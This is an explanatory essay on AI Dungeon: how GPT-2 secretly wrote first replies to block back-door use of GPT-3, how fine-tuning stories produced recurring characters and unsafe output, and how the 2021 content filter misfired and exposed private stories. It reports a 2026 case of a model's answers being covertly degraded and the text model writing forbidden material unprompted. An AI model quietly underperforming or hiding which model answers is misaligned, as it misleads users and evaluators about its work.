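These figures depend on how one scores the replies. Four of the pasted replies in the first run recommended the button that saves or spares more lives, which is B, but only one of them named it. If all four count as choosing B, the comparison is seven against four, a gap that would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The first run is therefore better evidence for the claim that the pasted Amalia answered less directly than for the claim that she understood less. All the replies also continue just two conversations, so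 even many more re-rolls would provide little evidence about other prompts.

The wording of the second run is more striking. All ten pasted replies begin with "(Sigh)" or "Oh", and none of the turn-by-turn replies do. A split that complete would happen by chance about one time in 92,000. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because anyone who looks for a pattern after reading the replies can find one, but it is still hard to believe the same process produced both sets.

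### What readers guessed

Andy Jones was fairly confident that Latitude changed a player's text before sending it to GPT-3, and that a conversation entered line by line would therefore reach the model in a different form from one pasted all at once. He also wondered whether the game added something after a re-roll to encourage a different reply. He suggested that much of the path dependence might therefore come from Dragon rather than GPT-3. Harth replied that he had assumed this all along.

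The guess was reasonable, although Latitude's guidebook says that Story mode does not change the player's text. If that was already true in 2020, any difference must have come from something small, such as a line break or a hidden marker.

Another reader pointed out that the game's output, unlike GPT-3's, could depend on much more than the last few thousand words. But Harth's interview was about 170 words, and the game sent the model roughly the last thousand tokens, so both versions would have fitted. A third reader thought some of the stupid answers might be jokes, since the web and the stories used for fine-tuning contain a lot of absurd humour. That could explain why Amalia wanted to press both buttons, but not why she would joke more after Harth pasted the conversation.

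The closest guess came from oceaninthemiddleofanisland, in *How far away is this from being implementable?*, a discussion of what GPT-3 could do. This player was trying to work out why someone else's Dragon wrote gibberish in Russian, and concluded that the "custom" option gave players Griffin whichever model they had selected. Choosing one of the ready-made openings and editing it avoided the problem. Even an attentive player could not reliably tell the models apart by reading their output. The same player had once used Griffin for a day without noticing, after a subscription ran out, because its Indonesian was still quite good.

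### Walton's disclosure

On 2 August 2020 Walton, posting as nickwalton00, explained that the first output after any custom prompt came from GPT-2. Latitude had done this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. Without it, anyone with a Dragon subscription could have pasted in any text and had GPT-3 continue it. Players could still reach GPT-3 just by taking another turn, but the change blocked the simplest method.

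Walton said that besides fine-tuning the model and trimming its output, Latitude disabled certain tokens to improve the text or make it safer. A disabled token can never appear, even if the model assigns it a high probability.

His explanation fits Harth's results well. When Harth pasted the conversation, Amalia's reply about the buttons was the first output after a custom prompt, so GPT-2 wrote it. In the turn-by-turn version, the first output was her answer about murder, and her reply about the buttons was the third, which came from GPT-3. Harth had unknowingly changed the model when he changed how he entered the text.

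This assumes that re-rolling the first output called GPT-2 again, which Walton did not say. If the re-rolls had gone to GPT-3, nine of the ten pasted replies would have come from the same model as the turn-by-turn replies. But the uniform sighs and ohs suggest that GPT-2 wrote all ten.

Another test could have distinguished between Walton's explanation and Jones's. Harth could have started a game with any opening, let GPT-2 produce its one reply, erased both and pasted in the interview. If the model caused the difference, about seven of ten replies should have chosen B, as before. If pasting caused it, the replies should have remained poor.

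One commenter graded the thread as an exercise in noticing confusion. Harth and Viliam got partial marks for admitting they had no explanation, and Jones got zero for inventing one. The zero seems harsh because Jones, though wrong about the mechanism, was right that the result might come from the game and not from GPT-3.

AI Dungeon's launch post had told paying players that Dragon would run on a GPT-3 based model, and one subscriber asked where Latitude had disclosed the exception. Walton answered that it affected an extremely small number of requests and that basically the entire game ran on GPT-3. This was true for ordinary players, since GPT-2 would write only one reply in a 50-turn adventure, or 2%. But a natural way to test a model is to paste in a question, read the reply and start again with another question, and anyone who did that would get GPT-2 every time. Another user told Walton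 that he was seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 from AI Dungeon than from OpenAI's own service, and Walton agreed to add a notice.

A participant in Harth's thread overstated the case by complaining of having wasted effort on getting good replies at every step, when only the first had mattered. GPT-2's opening reply stayed in the prompt, so a foolish one would have made GPT-3 more likely to continue with a foolish speaker. Even on GPT-3, the Amalia with unselected answers chose A three times, and the one with re-rolled answers never did. That difference is too small to settle anything, but it is in the direction we would expect from a mixture of characters.

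### Testing a product

To test a language model, an experimenter needs to know which model is running, exactly what text it receives and how the program samples from the model's probabilities. AI Dungeon players knew only what they had typed and what appeared on the screen. Latitude controlled everything in between and could change it without telling them. Players were therefore observing the behaviour of a product, and an apparent change in a character could be a change of model. A reader of Harth's transcripts might describe one Amalia who is decisive and another who is weary and sighs at every question, although the prompt specified the same woman both times.

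The same problem can arise on OpenAI's own service. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, one commenter observed that some people used a "best of" setting, which generates several continuations and returns the highest-ranked one. They were in effect testing a different algorithm from people who took a single continuation, though both groups called it GPT-3. Another commenter suggested a button for sharing a result along with all its settings. This would have shown differences in sampling, but not a model substitution that was missing from the settings.

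Walton's disclosure most weakens claims about GPT-3's limits that rest on a failed first reply. The reader who pasted in Robertson's opening question and got "recursive_sum()" had used the custom option, so that answer came from GPT-2. GPT-2 may also have written Robertson's own first reply without his knowing. His first conversation began with a poor explanation and improved after another prompt, as it would if GPT-2 wrote the explanation and GPT-3 the correction. His advice not to give up too soon was good, but the reason may have been that later replies came from GPT-3.

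Comparisons between a first reply and a later one are equally doubtful, and so is the advice to train the game by conversation, which relies on them. Estimates of how often GPT-3 succeeds are doubtful too. Even a rate measured only on later turns describes a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with some tokens disabled. The parentheses tests had a similar weakness, since many probably ran on a free model.

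The failures that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published are GPT-3's, because Douglas Summers-Stay ran the questions outside the game. But the second model may have affected which questions they selected. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) explain that they had dropped every question the game answered reasonably, without keeping a record, and they call their totals "essentially meaningless". If they entered each question as a custom opening, they were selecting questions that GPT-2 could not answer. Gwern attributed GPT-3's success on about half of them to better prompting, but in that case it may owe more to the change of model.

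Claims that the model *could* do something are more reliable. Hawking's estimate of two minutes for the bullet came many turns into the interview, so GPT-3 wrote it, and fine-tuning on adventure stories is unlikely to have taught it muzzle velocities. The estimate remains good evidence despite the interviewer's later note about the GPT-2 reply. The observation that players could call up almost any character also holds, whichever model wrote a given line, because both GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued the character in the prompt, though GPT-2 did it less well.

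### The same problem in 2026

Products still sometimes conceal what is answering. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, described two kinds of restriction. Requests about cybersecurity or biology went to a weaker model, and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 still answered requests about advanced AI development, but Anthropic limited the quality of those answers without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. As with Walton's "extremely small number", the low overall figure was little comfort to the people affected, in this case AI researchers.

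Critics called it "secret sabotage". The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), flagged requests would go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers connecting their own software would get a reason for any refusal.

Switching models can confuse a test even when the switch is visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had scored. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher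 score reflects what a customer with the fallback switched on would get, but nearly 38 points of it came from Opus 4.8's answers.

Researchers who use unofficial resellers have even less evidence of which model they are using. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 connections to named models at three of the services. Eleven connections failed a check that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks are probabilistic and that a drop in performance doesn't prove a substitution. They recommend that researchers state in their papers which service supplied the model and verify the model where possible. Harth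 had stated his service and selected the right model, but without Walton's disclosure he had no direct way to verify which model was answering.

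## The characters that kept coming back

Players couldn't see which model was writing, but they could compare their stories, and the same names kept turning up. Count Grey would appear in unrelated adventures, show god-like powers and derail the plot. Players on 4chan joked about his secret agenda. TV Tropes' *YMMV / AI Dungeon 2*, a fan-written page, also lists the fantasy character Kyros, the vampire Victoria, the mad scientists Dr. Kessel and Dr. Kovas, and the svelk, who were usually a people of some kind.

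Cecilia, who answered a question meant for Stephen Hawking, had also appeared without any introduction. Choosing words at random will produce an unexpected character now and then, but it doesn't explain why unconnected players kept meeting the same count.

Some repetitions had simpler causes. The squire Jake in *Here Be Dragons*, the wizard Ragnar in 50 Years of Text Games and a peasant named Amalia on the TV Tropes page all live in the kingdom of Larion because the game's standard fantasy opening put them there. Another running joke, in which the player imagines eating a "maclanky" raw, then cooked, then boiled, looks like the old problem of models getting stuck in loops. Count Grey, by contrast, was in neither the standard opening nor the player's text, so the model must have learned the character in training.

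### The stories and their authors

Walton's post about the December 2019 version, which mxdwn quotes, named ChooseYourStory.com as the source of his fine-tuning text, but he hadn't asked the site's writers. One member complained that Walton had taken tons of stories without warning, and feared that newcomers would swarm the small community. According to 50 Years of Text Games, some writers were upset to discover the scraped text of their stories in a public account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Walton apologised and joined the community's chat server, which satisfied at least some of them. In later months, writers noticed that their characters' names appeared suspiciously often in AI Dungeon stories.

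The copy on GitHub was the clearer grievance, because anyone could download whole stories from it without visiting the site or learning who wrote them. Using a villain's name in a generated adventure borrows much less, but it was still odd that players came to know Count Grey as a joke without knowing he had an author.

In May 2021, during the dispute over Latitude's new content filter, someone using the name AuroraPurgatio published an analysis of text_adventures.txt, the file that Walton had used. Walton had deleted it from the game's public code on 8 December 2019, three days after the launch, but it was still recoverable because GitHub keeps earlier versions. The program that had downloaded the 93 hand-picked stories was also still there. Another program had joined the stories into one file.

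The day before Walton deleted the file, he confirmed on Twitter, "Yep that's the data it was trained on," and added that he should probably move it somewhere else.

AuroraPurgatio searched the file with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and printed passages about the recurring characters. The svelk, a kind of dark elf, appear in the opening paragraph. Dr. Kovas is a villainous professor of psychology, which is close to the mad scientist players knew. Players also remembered Dr. Kessel as a mad scientist, but in the file he is a cultist. The title "Dr." may have led the model to write him as a scientist, since its training data included many other doctors.

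Walton's tweet settles the matter only for GPT-2, because the GPT-3 models arrived seven months later. Mind Matters quotes him saying that Latitude fine-tuned the new model on "AI Dungeon data". That could have been the same file, adventures people had played in the game, or both. If it included players' adventures, GPT-3 could have learned about Count Grey from stories in which GPT-2 had inserted him.

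### Typing a name into the game

To show that the newer models had learned from the file, AuroraPurgatio mentioned the svelk, Kovas, Kessel, Kyros, Count Grey and another recurring character, Lord Rostov, in the live game. The game tended to give them the roles they have in the file. AuroraPurgatio took this as proof that all the game's models were still based on the file on 25 May 2021.

The names alone prove nothing here, because any competent language model is likely to reuse "Count Grey" once a player has typed it into the prompt. It would do the same with the name of a count the player had just made up.

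The roles are better evidence, though how much better depends on the name. The Rostovs are a family of counts in *War and Peace*, so a model that was never trained on the file would probably make Lord Rostov an aristocrat anyway. "Svelk" is more useful because the word means almost nothing outside these stories. If a player types only that the svelk have reached the gate, and the model writes about dark elves who serve an emperor, the word was probably in its training text. That text may have been OpenAI's training data rather than the file, since the stories were on the public web. The problem that spoiled Harth's experiment with the two buttons also applies here. If GPT-2 still wrote the first reply to a custom opening in 2021, a tester who typed a name there and read only that reply was testing GPT-2, whose training data Walton had already confirmed.

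Appearances that nobody asked for avoid most of these difficulties. When Count Grey enters a story that has not mentioned him, the prompt doesn't explain his name. OpenAI's training data doesn't explain it well either, because a model trained only on the web at large would be unlikely to produce an amateur writer's villain rather than Dracula.

But we can't tell from players' reports how often this happened. Players shared adventures that included Count Grey because he was funny, and had no reason to share the ones without him. Some probably typed his name to join in the joke. A fair test would use a thousand openings in which an unnamed stranger arrives, and count the names the model chose after the first reply. Running the same openings on OpenAI's own service would show how often GPT-3 chose those names without Latitude's fine-tuning. If Count Grey came up ten times in the game and never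 on OpenAI's service, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries.

Hobbyists later trained a different model on very similar stories and advertised it as having many of AI Dungeon's tropes. This gives some indirect support to the idea that the stories were the cause, though it comes from a promotional description rather than a measurement.

### How 30 megabytes could matter

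The 30-megabyte file was tiny compared with GPT-3's training data. At about four characters per token, it held roughly 7.5 million tokens, or one for every 40,000 that OpenAI had used.

This comparison understates the file's importance, because fine-tuning comes last and no further training on ordinary web pages followed to reverse its changes to the parameters. Just an hour of further training on gibberish can make a medium-sized GPT-2 produce gibberish even when the prompt is sensible English.

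Walton's file was readable text, and training on it left most of the model's abilities intact. The file had the strongest influence on prompts that resembled it, and the game's prompts resembled it closely. Both addressed the reader as "you" and put an angle bracket before each action. Text in that format is rare on the web, so much of what the model had learned about continuing it came from the 93 stories. A request for computer code looked quite different, so the svelk would seldom appear in the response.

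Some stories also took up much more of the file than others. By AuroraPurgatio's line numbers, the story that opens the file with the svelk continues past line 28,000, and the last passage in the analysis about Dr. Kessel comes just before line 280,000. If the file ends soon after that, one story takes up about a tenth of it, compared with about 1% for an average story. Branching fiction can add to the imbalance because a program has to follow one path at a time to turn it into continuous text. If the program repeats the shared opening for every path, the characters in that opening appear many times.

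Suppose a stranger is about to give his name, and the original model would generate "Count Grey" once in 100,000 times. Suppose fine-tuning raises this to once in 200. A player who re-rolls the passage will still almost certainly get someone else. But if a long adventure introduces 20 new characters, the chance of meeting Count Grey at least once is about 10% (1 − 0.995^20), compared with 0.02% before. With six such names, each equally likely, the chance of meeting at least one of them is about 46%. Players can therefore keep meeting the same few characters even though the model generates other names 97% of the time.

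These probabilities apply only where the prompt doesn't already settle who a character is. If the player writes that the stranger is her sister Agnes, there is no name left to choose. Once the program has drawn Count Grey, his name is in the prompt too, so he is likely to stay in the story for a while.

The same thing can happen with plot turns. Players made fun of how often the game skipped ahead in time, and passages in the file do cover a month or more in a sentence, which helps an author who has to end dozens of branches. TV Tropes also records the line "You feel a sudden pain in your chest", which the game used to kill or disable the player's character. This line is harder to attribute to the file because a sudden pain can follow almost any scene, so the model might have produced it often even if it was uncommon in the stories.

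### Habits without a fixed persona

Count Grey's persistence may seem to conflict with the claim that the model had no fixed persona. The mixture of characters can accommodate both. Each character has a prior weight, meaning how probable the character is before the details of the prompt are taken into account. For any two characters A and B,

odds of A over B, given the prompt = prior odds × p(prompt | A) / p(prompt | B)

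Fine-tuning changes the prior odds, while the player's text determines the fraction on the right.

Suppose a doctor comes into the room. Before fine-tuning, the model might give a weight of 0.95 to an ordinary doctor and 0.05 to a mad scientist. After fine-tuning on stories with Kovas and Kessel in them, the weights might be 0.6 and 0.4. "A doctor comes in" fits both equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the player has a 40% chance of getting the mad scientist. Now suppose she adds a sentence saying that this doctor has treated her family for years and always brings sweets. If those details are 50 times as likely in a story about an ordinary doctor, the mad scientist's weight falls to about 1.3%, which is below the 5% it had before fine-tuning.

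So a model can lack a fixed persona and still be more likely to produce some characters than others. The recurring names show what the model tended to write when the prompt was vague, which happened quite often because players typed commands like "look around".

A player could make Count Grey a baker, so he was not the model's own character in any deeper sense. The plot habits come closer to a persona because they could appear whoever was in the scene, as a novelist's favourite devices do, but a habit of skipping ahead in time doesn't show what a speaker knows or believes.

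### Unsafe material in the training data

The file also contained a lot of violent and sexual material, some of it involving minors. Several of the recurring characters came from those stories. Players had joked about Count Grey and the svelk for more than a year before they learned from the analysis what these characters had done in the original stories.

AuroraPurgatio criticized Latitude rather than the writers, whose fiction is legal in the United States. By then the company was punishing players over content that its own model had learned to write, and AuroraPurgatio called the fine-tuning the primary source of that content. AuroraPurgatio also wrote that Latitude's employees had selected the material manually, but Walton built the file before he founded the company, and he could have chosen the 93 stories by hand without reading them. Thirty megabytes is about five million words, which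 would take some 350 hours to read, or less if many passages are repeated. It seems more likely that nobody had read the whole file than that someone had read it and approved.

Latitude later acknowledged in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that players had found unsafe data in its fine-tuning set and that it should have screened the text better before using it. It removed the material and trained a new model. The admission also makes it much more likely that the GPT-3 models had learned from the ChooseYourStory file, since those were the models in use when players made the discovery.

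The new model still wrote unsafe content. On further review, Latitude found that OpenAI's base model "also contained unsafe data", presumably meaning its training data. Latitude had an interest in sharing the blame, but the claim is easy to believe because the model was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from the web.

The retraining also counts against the claim that fine-tuning was the primary source. If it had been the only source, removing the material should have ended the problem. The fine-tuning may still have made such scenes much more frequent, as it did with Count Grey. Measuring the increase would require comparing how often the old and new models produced these scenes from the same harmless prompts, and Latitude published no such figures. It conceded that some players had lost their accounts over passages they hadn't written.

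## The content filter of April 2021

On 26 April 2021, without warning players, Latitude switched on a filter meant to stop AI Dungeon from generating sexual content involving children. The filter blocked harmless stories, Latitude's staff read private ones, and a program automatically banned players, some by mistake. Most of the anger that followed was about these failures, not the rule itself.

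In February, Walton had told Utah Business that Latitude would rather help players avoid content they disliked than restrict it. He also said that developers of traditional games program each possibility from scratch, whereas developers of games built on a language model start with everything possible and have to add constraints. Latitude had not yet worked out how to add them.

### OpenAI's demand and the unannounced test

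According to AI Dungeon's account, Latitude learned early in 2021 that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children, and it told OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* instead credits a new monitoring system with the discovery and says OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. These may have been separate discoveries, since Latitude described published stories and Techdirt described text that passed through the model.

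OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material, and Latitude agreed with the change. According to Latitude, OpenAI let it choose between using OpenAI's filters and building its own very quickly. OpenAI's filters also excluded sex and fantasy violence, so they would have blocked much of an ordinary dungeon crawl. Latitude decided to build its own. OpenAI was its only supplier of language models, and Latitude says it was at real risk of being shut down. Latitude wrote this account after changing suppliers, and OpenAI might describe the deadline differently.

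On 26 April some players with adult stories began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say." Nobody had told them about a test. They compared notes and worked out that the blocked stories involved minors or bestiality. The next day Latitude said in a statement that the test targeted sexual content involving minors, including fictional ones. It admitted that the lack of notice had surprised even the community's moderators. It also promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity, as TechSpot (2021) reported.

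The statement did not calm players. The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Moderators of the unofficial server on Discord, a chat service, had to close it temporarily so they could sleep. According to Utah Business, Latitude had still not addressed the complaints three weeks later. This may be partly because OpenAI had to approve all of Latitude's communications at the time, as Latitude later disclosed in *Taskup Data Incident*.

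### Words without their context

Latitude has not published the filter's rules. It calls the filter simple, and Techdirt describes it as a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases.

The best-known false alarm is "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". A program that searches for a number followed by "year-old" would treat the laptop's age as a child's, because it doesn't check which noun the age describes. "Turn on" also has a sexual meaning, so one guess that fits the result is that the filter looked for sexual expressions near a child's age.

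Latitude could have added an exception for laptops, but it would then have needed others for whisky, oak trees and wars. Players could type anything, so no list of exceptions could be complete.

Players found many other mistakes. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes two stories from one Reddit user. The filter flagged the first, about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, right after a swear word. In the second, the player's character was a mother, and the filter stopped the model from mentioning her children at all, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. TechSpot found a complaint about a flagged question that called a British boy in a green jacket stupid. Walton told Vice that both of the Reddit user's flags were errors and that Latitude was working on a way to report them.

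Vice also saw screenshots of stories that the filter should have flagged and didn't. A shorter list would have spared the ballerina but missed more real violations. To reduce both kinds of error, the filter needed more information about what a sentence meant.

Latitude's later *What happened to Banned Words?* describes a related problem with a feature that let players make chosen words less likely in the model's output. Because the feature worked on tokens, banning "car" could also suppress "cartoon", "carry" and "scar", while the capitalized "Car" might get through as a different token. Latitude dropped the feature and now advises players to describe the story they want in plain language. It warns that an instruction to avoid a subject can bring the subject up, because the instruction is part of the prompt.

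The usual alternative to a word list is a classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. It can learn that "8-year-old" means something different before "laptop" than before "girl". OpenAI already had an automated filter for GPT-3's output, but *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) notes that the company's documentation described it as a beta version with a higher rate of false alarms. The filter once gave a warning about an entirely positive text that contained the word "lesbian".

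OpenAI's later work paid more attention to rare violations. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe classifiers built with carefully defined categories and active learning, in which developers choose the most informative new examples for people to label. They report better results than off-the-shelf models. Moderating games remained difficult, though. *Can AI Moderate Online Communities?* (2023) found that OpenAI's default moderation model classed "this character will exterminate that character" as violence. In user tests for *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025), OpenAI's filters still interfered with combat scenes.

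Even a company that monitors its own assistant makes both kinds of error. *Clio* (2024), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that safety classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain a lot of personal information. The classifiers also flagged too few of the requests in one cluster of explicit content.

### A rare offence and a common mistake

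When violations are rare, most of the sentences a filter flags can be harmless, even if it correctly passes nearly every harmless sentence. Latitude has published no error rates, so the following example is invented.

Suppose players send one million inputs and 0.1% of them break the rule. The filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless inputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
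|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 9%. If b is the share of inputs that break the rule, c the share of violations that the filter catches and f the share of harmless inputs that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

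Catching every violation would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. The share depends just as heavily on b, the fraction of inputs that broke the rule, which nobody outside the companies knew. If one input in a hundred broke the rule, about half of the original filter's flags would be correct.

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) makes the same argument about detecting the accounts of offenders, who are a very small share of any large service's users. For its alarms to be equally trustworthy, a classifier must be much more accurate when the group it looks for is rare than when it is common. The 1% in the example is also not pessimistic, since *SoK* (2023), a review of moderation for encrypted messages, estimates that machine-learning classifiers could expose between 1% and 10%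 of harmless messages to moderators. AI Dungeon's filter, a word list built in a hurry, was probably no more accurate than those classifiers.

This arithmetic may reconcile two accounts of the filter. Screen Rant (2021) reported that it mostly worked and that false alarms seemed to be the exception, while players filled Reddit with examples of false alarms. In the invented case, the filter lets through 99% of harmless inputs, which fits Screen Rant's impression, but ten out of eleven flags are mistakes.

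The errors also added up for frequent players. If every harmless line had the same independent 1% chance of setting off the filter, a player who typed 100 of them would have a 63% chance of setting it off at least once (1 − 0.99^100). In practice the risk depended on the subject, so a story about a mother would set off the filter repeatedly, while a story about skeletons might never do so.

Automatic bans made such errors more serious. Latitude has not said how many flags led to a ban. If it took three, then at the rates in the example, a player who wrote 300 harmless lines would have had a 58% chance of losing the account. Having a person check each flag before a ban would have prevented most of these mistakes, but it would have meant reading thousands of innocent players' stories.

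### Who read the private stories

Latitude's statement of 27 April said that the company reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. The reviews covered unpublished adventures too. Latitude said on Discord that a moderator would stop reading if a flag looked mistaken. If it looked correct, the moderator might check the player's other stories for more violations.

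Moderators have to read a passage to find out whether it breaks the rules, although Walton told Vice that people looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that did. In the hypothetical example, moderators would read about 10,000 harmless passages to confirm 950 violations. Reading all of these passages at one minute each would take about 180 hours, and Latitude had about 20 employees.

Players had further reason to worry about privacy that week. A security researcher called AetherDevSecOps published a report on a flaw in the game's systems that had exposed unpublished adventures and their writers' usernames. The researcher estimated from this data that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit and that nearly half carried an adult label. Many players had therefore written things they would not want a stranger to connect with their names.

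Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* dates the access to 15–19 April and says the company fixed the flaw promptly. As far as Latitude knows, only the researcher used it. Gizmodo reported that both sides agreed no passwords or email addresses had leaked. The researcher also said that the same flaw had appeared once before. The researcher had told only Latitude the first time, but this time told the players as well, to put pressure on the company. Latitude did not notify players until nearly six months after the incident, a delay it has since called too long.

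Another leak was more directly connected to the filtering. On 27 May Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan. They came from a contractor at Taskup, a company labelling text for one of OpenAI's suppliers. The contractor's job was to help OpenAI identify sexual content involving children. Latitude said that OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have details that could identify a player, but these never became public. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the supplier.

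The leak exposed a conflict between accuracy and privacy. It was hard to give players both fewer false alarms and no human readers, because a classifier that uses context needs examples that people have read and labelled. Examples from the game are the most useful, because they include things that confuse a filter trained on other text, such as swearing ballerinas and old laptops. A company can ask for volunteers, remove names or pay people to write artificial examples, but all of these take time, which Latitude says it did not have.

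### The rule and the method

OpenAI had the simplest position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". OpenAI had a strong case for setting such a rule. GPT-3 ran on its computers, so OpenAI was itself producing the text players requested and could reasonably refuse to produce this kind. It had a much weaker case for the deadline and for filters that also blocked sword fights.

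Some players asked how a filter on invented stories would protect any real person. In the companies' public statements, Altman spoke about the sort of future he wanted for AI, and Latitude spoke about the content it would tolerate on its platform. Neither statement depended on an answer to the players' question, since a company can refuse to generate something without proving that each instance causes harm. The question is a stronger objection to reading people's private stories, because that definitely intrudes on many innocent players.

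Latitude was in a difficult position because OpenAI, its supplier, could close the game, while players were used to almost complete freedom. But it cannot blame OpenAI for everything that went wrong. In its own account, Latitude does not say that OpenAI required a secret test or an automatic ban based on a crude filter. It does say that it had to review stories by hand to comply with OpenAI's policy. It has apologised for not explaining this at the time, and says it no longer works with employees and consultants whose advice led to decisions it now disagrees with.

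The players who spoke to Vice accepted that Latitude had to moderate content but objected to how it did so. One had used the game to explore fantasies that his wife did not share, and said a broken algorithm was a poor excuse for invading his privacy. Another, CabbieCat, had used it to deal with having been sexually abused as a child, because the player could pause or rewrite a scene at any time. CabbieCat did not feel that Latitude had made the changes to protect survivors of such abuse, and compared the changes to finding "a hidden camera in the bedroom".

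This is a serious objection, since a rule meant to protect children had exposed an adult survivor's private writing. A flagged story about abuse could have come from somebody the rule was meant to help, and a moderator reading one passage might not be able to tell. This doesn't mean that Latitude should have had no filter.

Other players worried that the filter would expand to block more content. On 26 April one wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that the rules would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded over time". There was already some evidence for this. The first test had also blocked stories about bestiality, which the next day's statement did not mention. And when Latitude announced a new arrangement in August, it referred to OpenAI's "broader filters that go beyond Latitude's content policies", which implies that players had been encountering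 them.

The restrictions spread for a time, apparently because of the supplier. But Latitude kept its promise to allow adult content, and the limits on private play in 2026 are narrower than those in the summer of 2021.

### Passages the player had not written

The filter treated violations as the player's doing, even though the model wrote most of the text and could introduce forbidden material unprompted. Screen Rant reported complaints that harmless scenes with child characters had turned sexual without encouragement from the player. The unsafe stories in the training data probably made this more likely, and GPT-3 had no dislikes that might have led it to change the subject.

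The game's design made it easy to blame players for text the model had written. Suppose a player types a harmless line and the model replies with a passage that breaks the rule. When the player types another harmless line, the model's next input contains the recent story as well as the new line, so a filter that checks the input finds the forbidden passage and flags the player's account. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's study said the suspensions had worked this way. Latitude hasn't confirmed this, but it would explain the mistaken bans that the company later admitted.

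Even if the model rarely wrote forbidden material unprompted, it could account for many violations. In another invented case, players seek such material in 500 of a million turns and get it half the time, which produces 250 passages. In the other 999,500 turns, the model writes it unprompted once every 5,000 turns, which produces about 200 more. About 44% of the forbidden passages would then appear in the games of players who had never wanted them.

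Latitude could have separated the text that players typed from the text that the model generated, because the wrapper handled both. Banning people only for what they had typed would have been fairer but still imperfect, because a player can request a scene in general terms and leave the details to the model. One player can also re-roll until the model writes a forbidden scene, while another re-rolls to get rid of it, so the same passage might appear in both games. A moderator could tell who had sought it only by checking what each player did before and after it appeared, which would mean reading even more of the story.

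*The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) argues that a clear chain of responsibility is often lost between the original data, the models trained on it and the larger systems that use another company's AI. In AI Dungeon, for example, the chain ran from amateur writers through Walton, OpenAI and Latitude to the player, who was the easiest to punish and had no say in the training data.

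This means that a forbidden passage in a player's adventure is weak evidence of intent unless the moderator knows whether the player or the model introduced it. According to TechSpot, moderators had banned people for deliberately creating such material, and a ban is a reasonable response to that.

### Flagged stories and other models

In mid-August 2021 Latitude announced an agreement with OpenAI. If an input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Human review of private stories ended the same month.

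The arrangement gave both companies most of what they wanted. OpenAI no longer had to generate text that its filter rejected, and players could continue even if the filter rejected something harmless, such as a mention of an old laptop. Latitude warned players that its own models would respond more slowly. It had also switched models in the middle of games in 2020, when GPT-2 wrote the first reply, but had not told players then.

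Some players had already gone elsewhere. NovelAI, a rival service, appeared soon after the April announcement and planned to use GPT-Neo, an openly available model outside OpenAI's control. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's Discord server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days, before the service had reached its first test version. That was less than 1% of AI Dungeon's million or so players, and some members may have kept playing AI Dungeon, but the growth showed that a supplier's rules could create a market for competitors. The same has since happened with AI companions. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, found that users of Replika and character.ai commonly responded to tighter restrictions by recommending services with looser ones.

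Latitude also reduced its dependence on OpenAI. A later company roadmap lists a new version of Griffin, the game's free model, built on the openly available GPT-J. It also lists the return of Explore, which let players browse each other's stories until it was switched off during the dispute.

The main replacement was Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) attributes the change partly to OpenAI's restrictions on violence, which interfered with quests, swords and fights. The piece is an advertisement for AI21 Labs, but Latitude made the same complaint itself. The advertisement also shows that money mattered. Latitude first tried the largest Jurassic-1 model, with 178 billion parameters, and then moved to one with 17 billion, which was cheaper and faster. To make up for the smaller size, the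 game could generate several replies and choose the best.

### The Walls Approach

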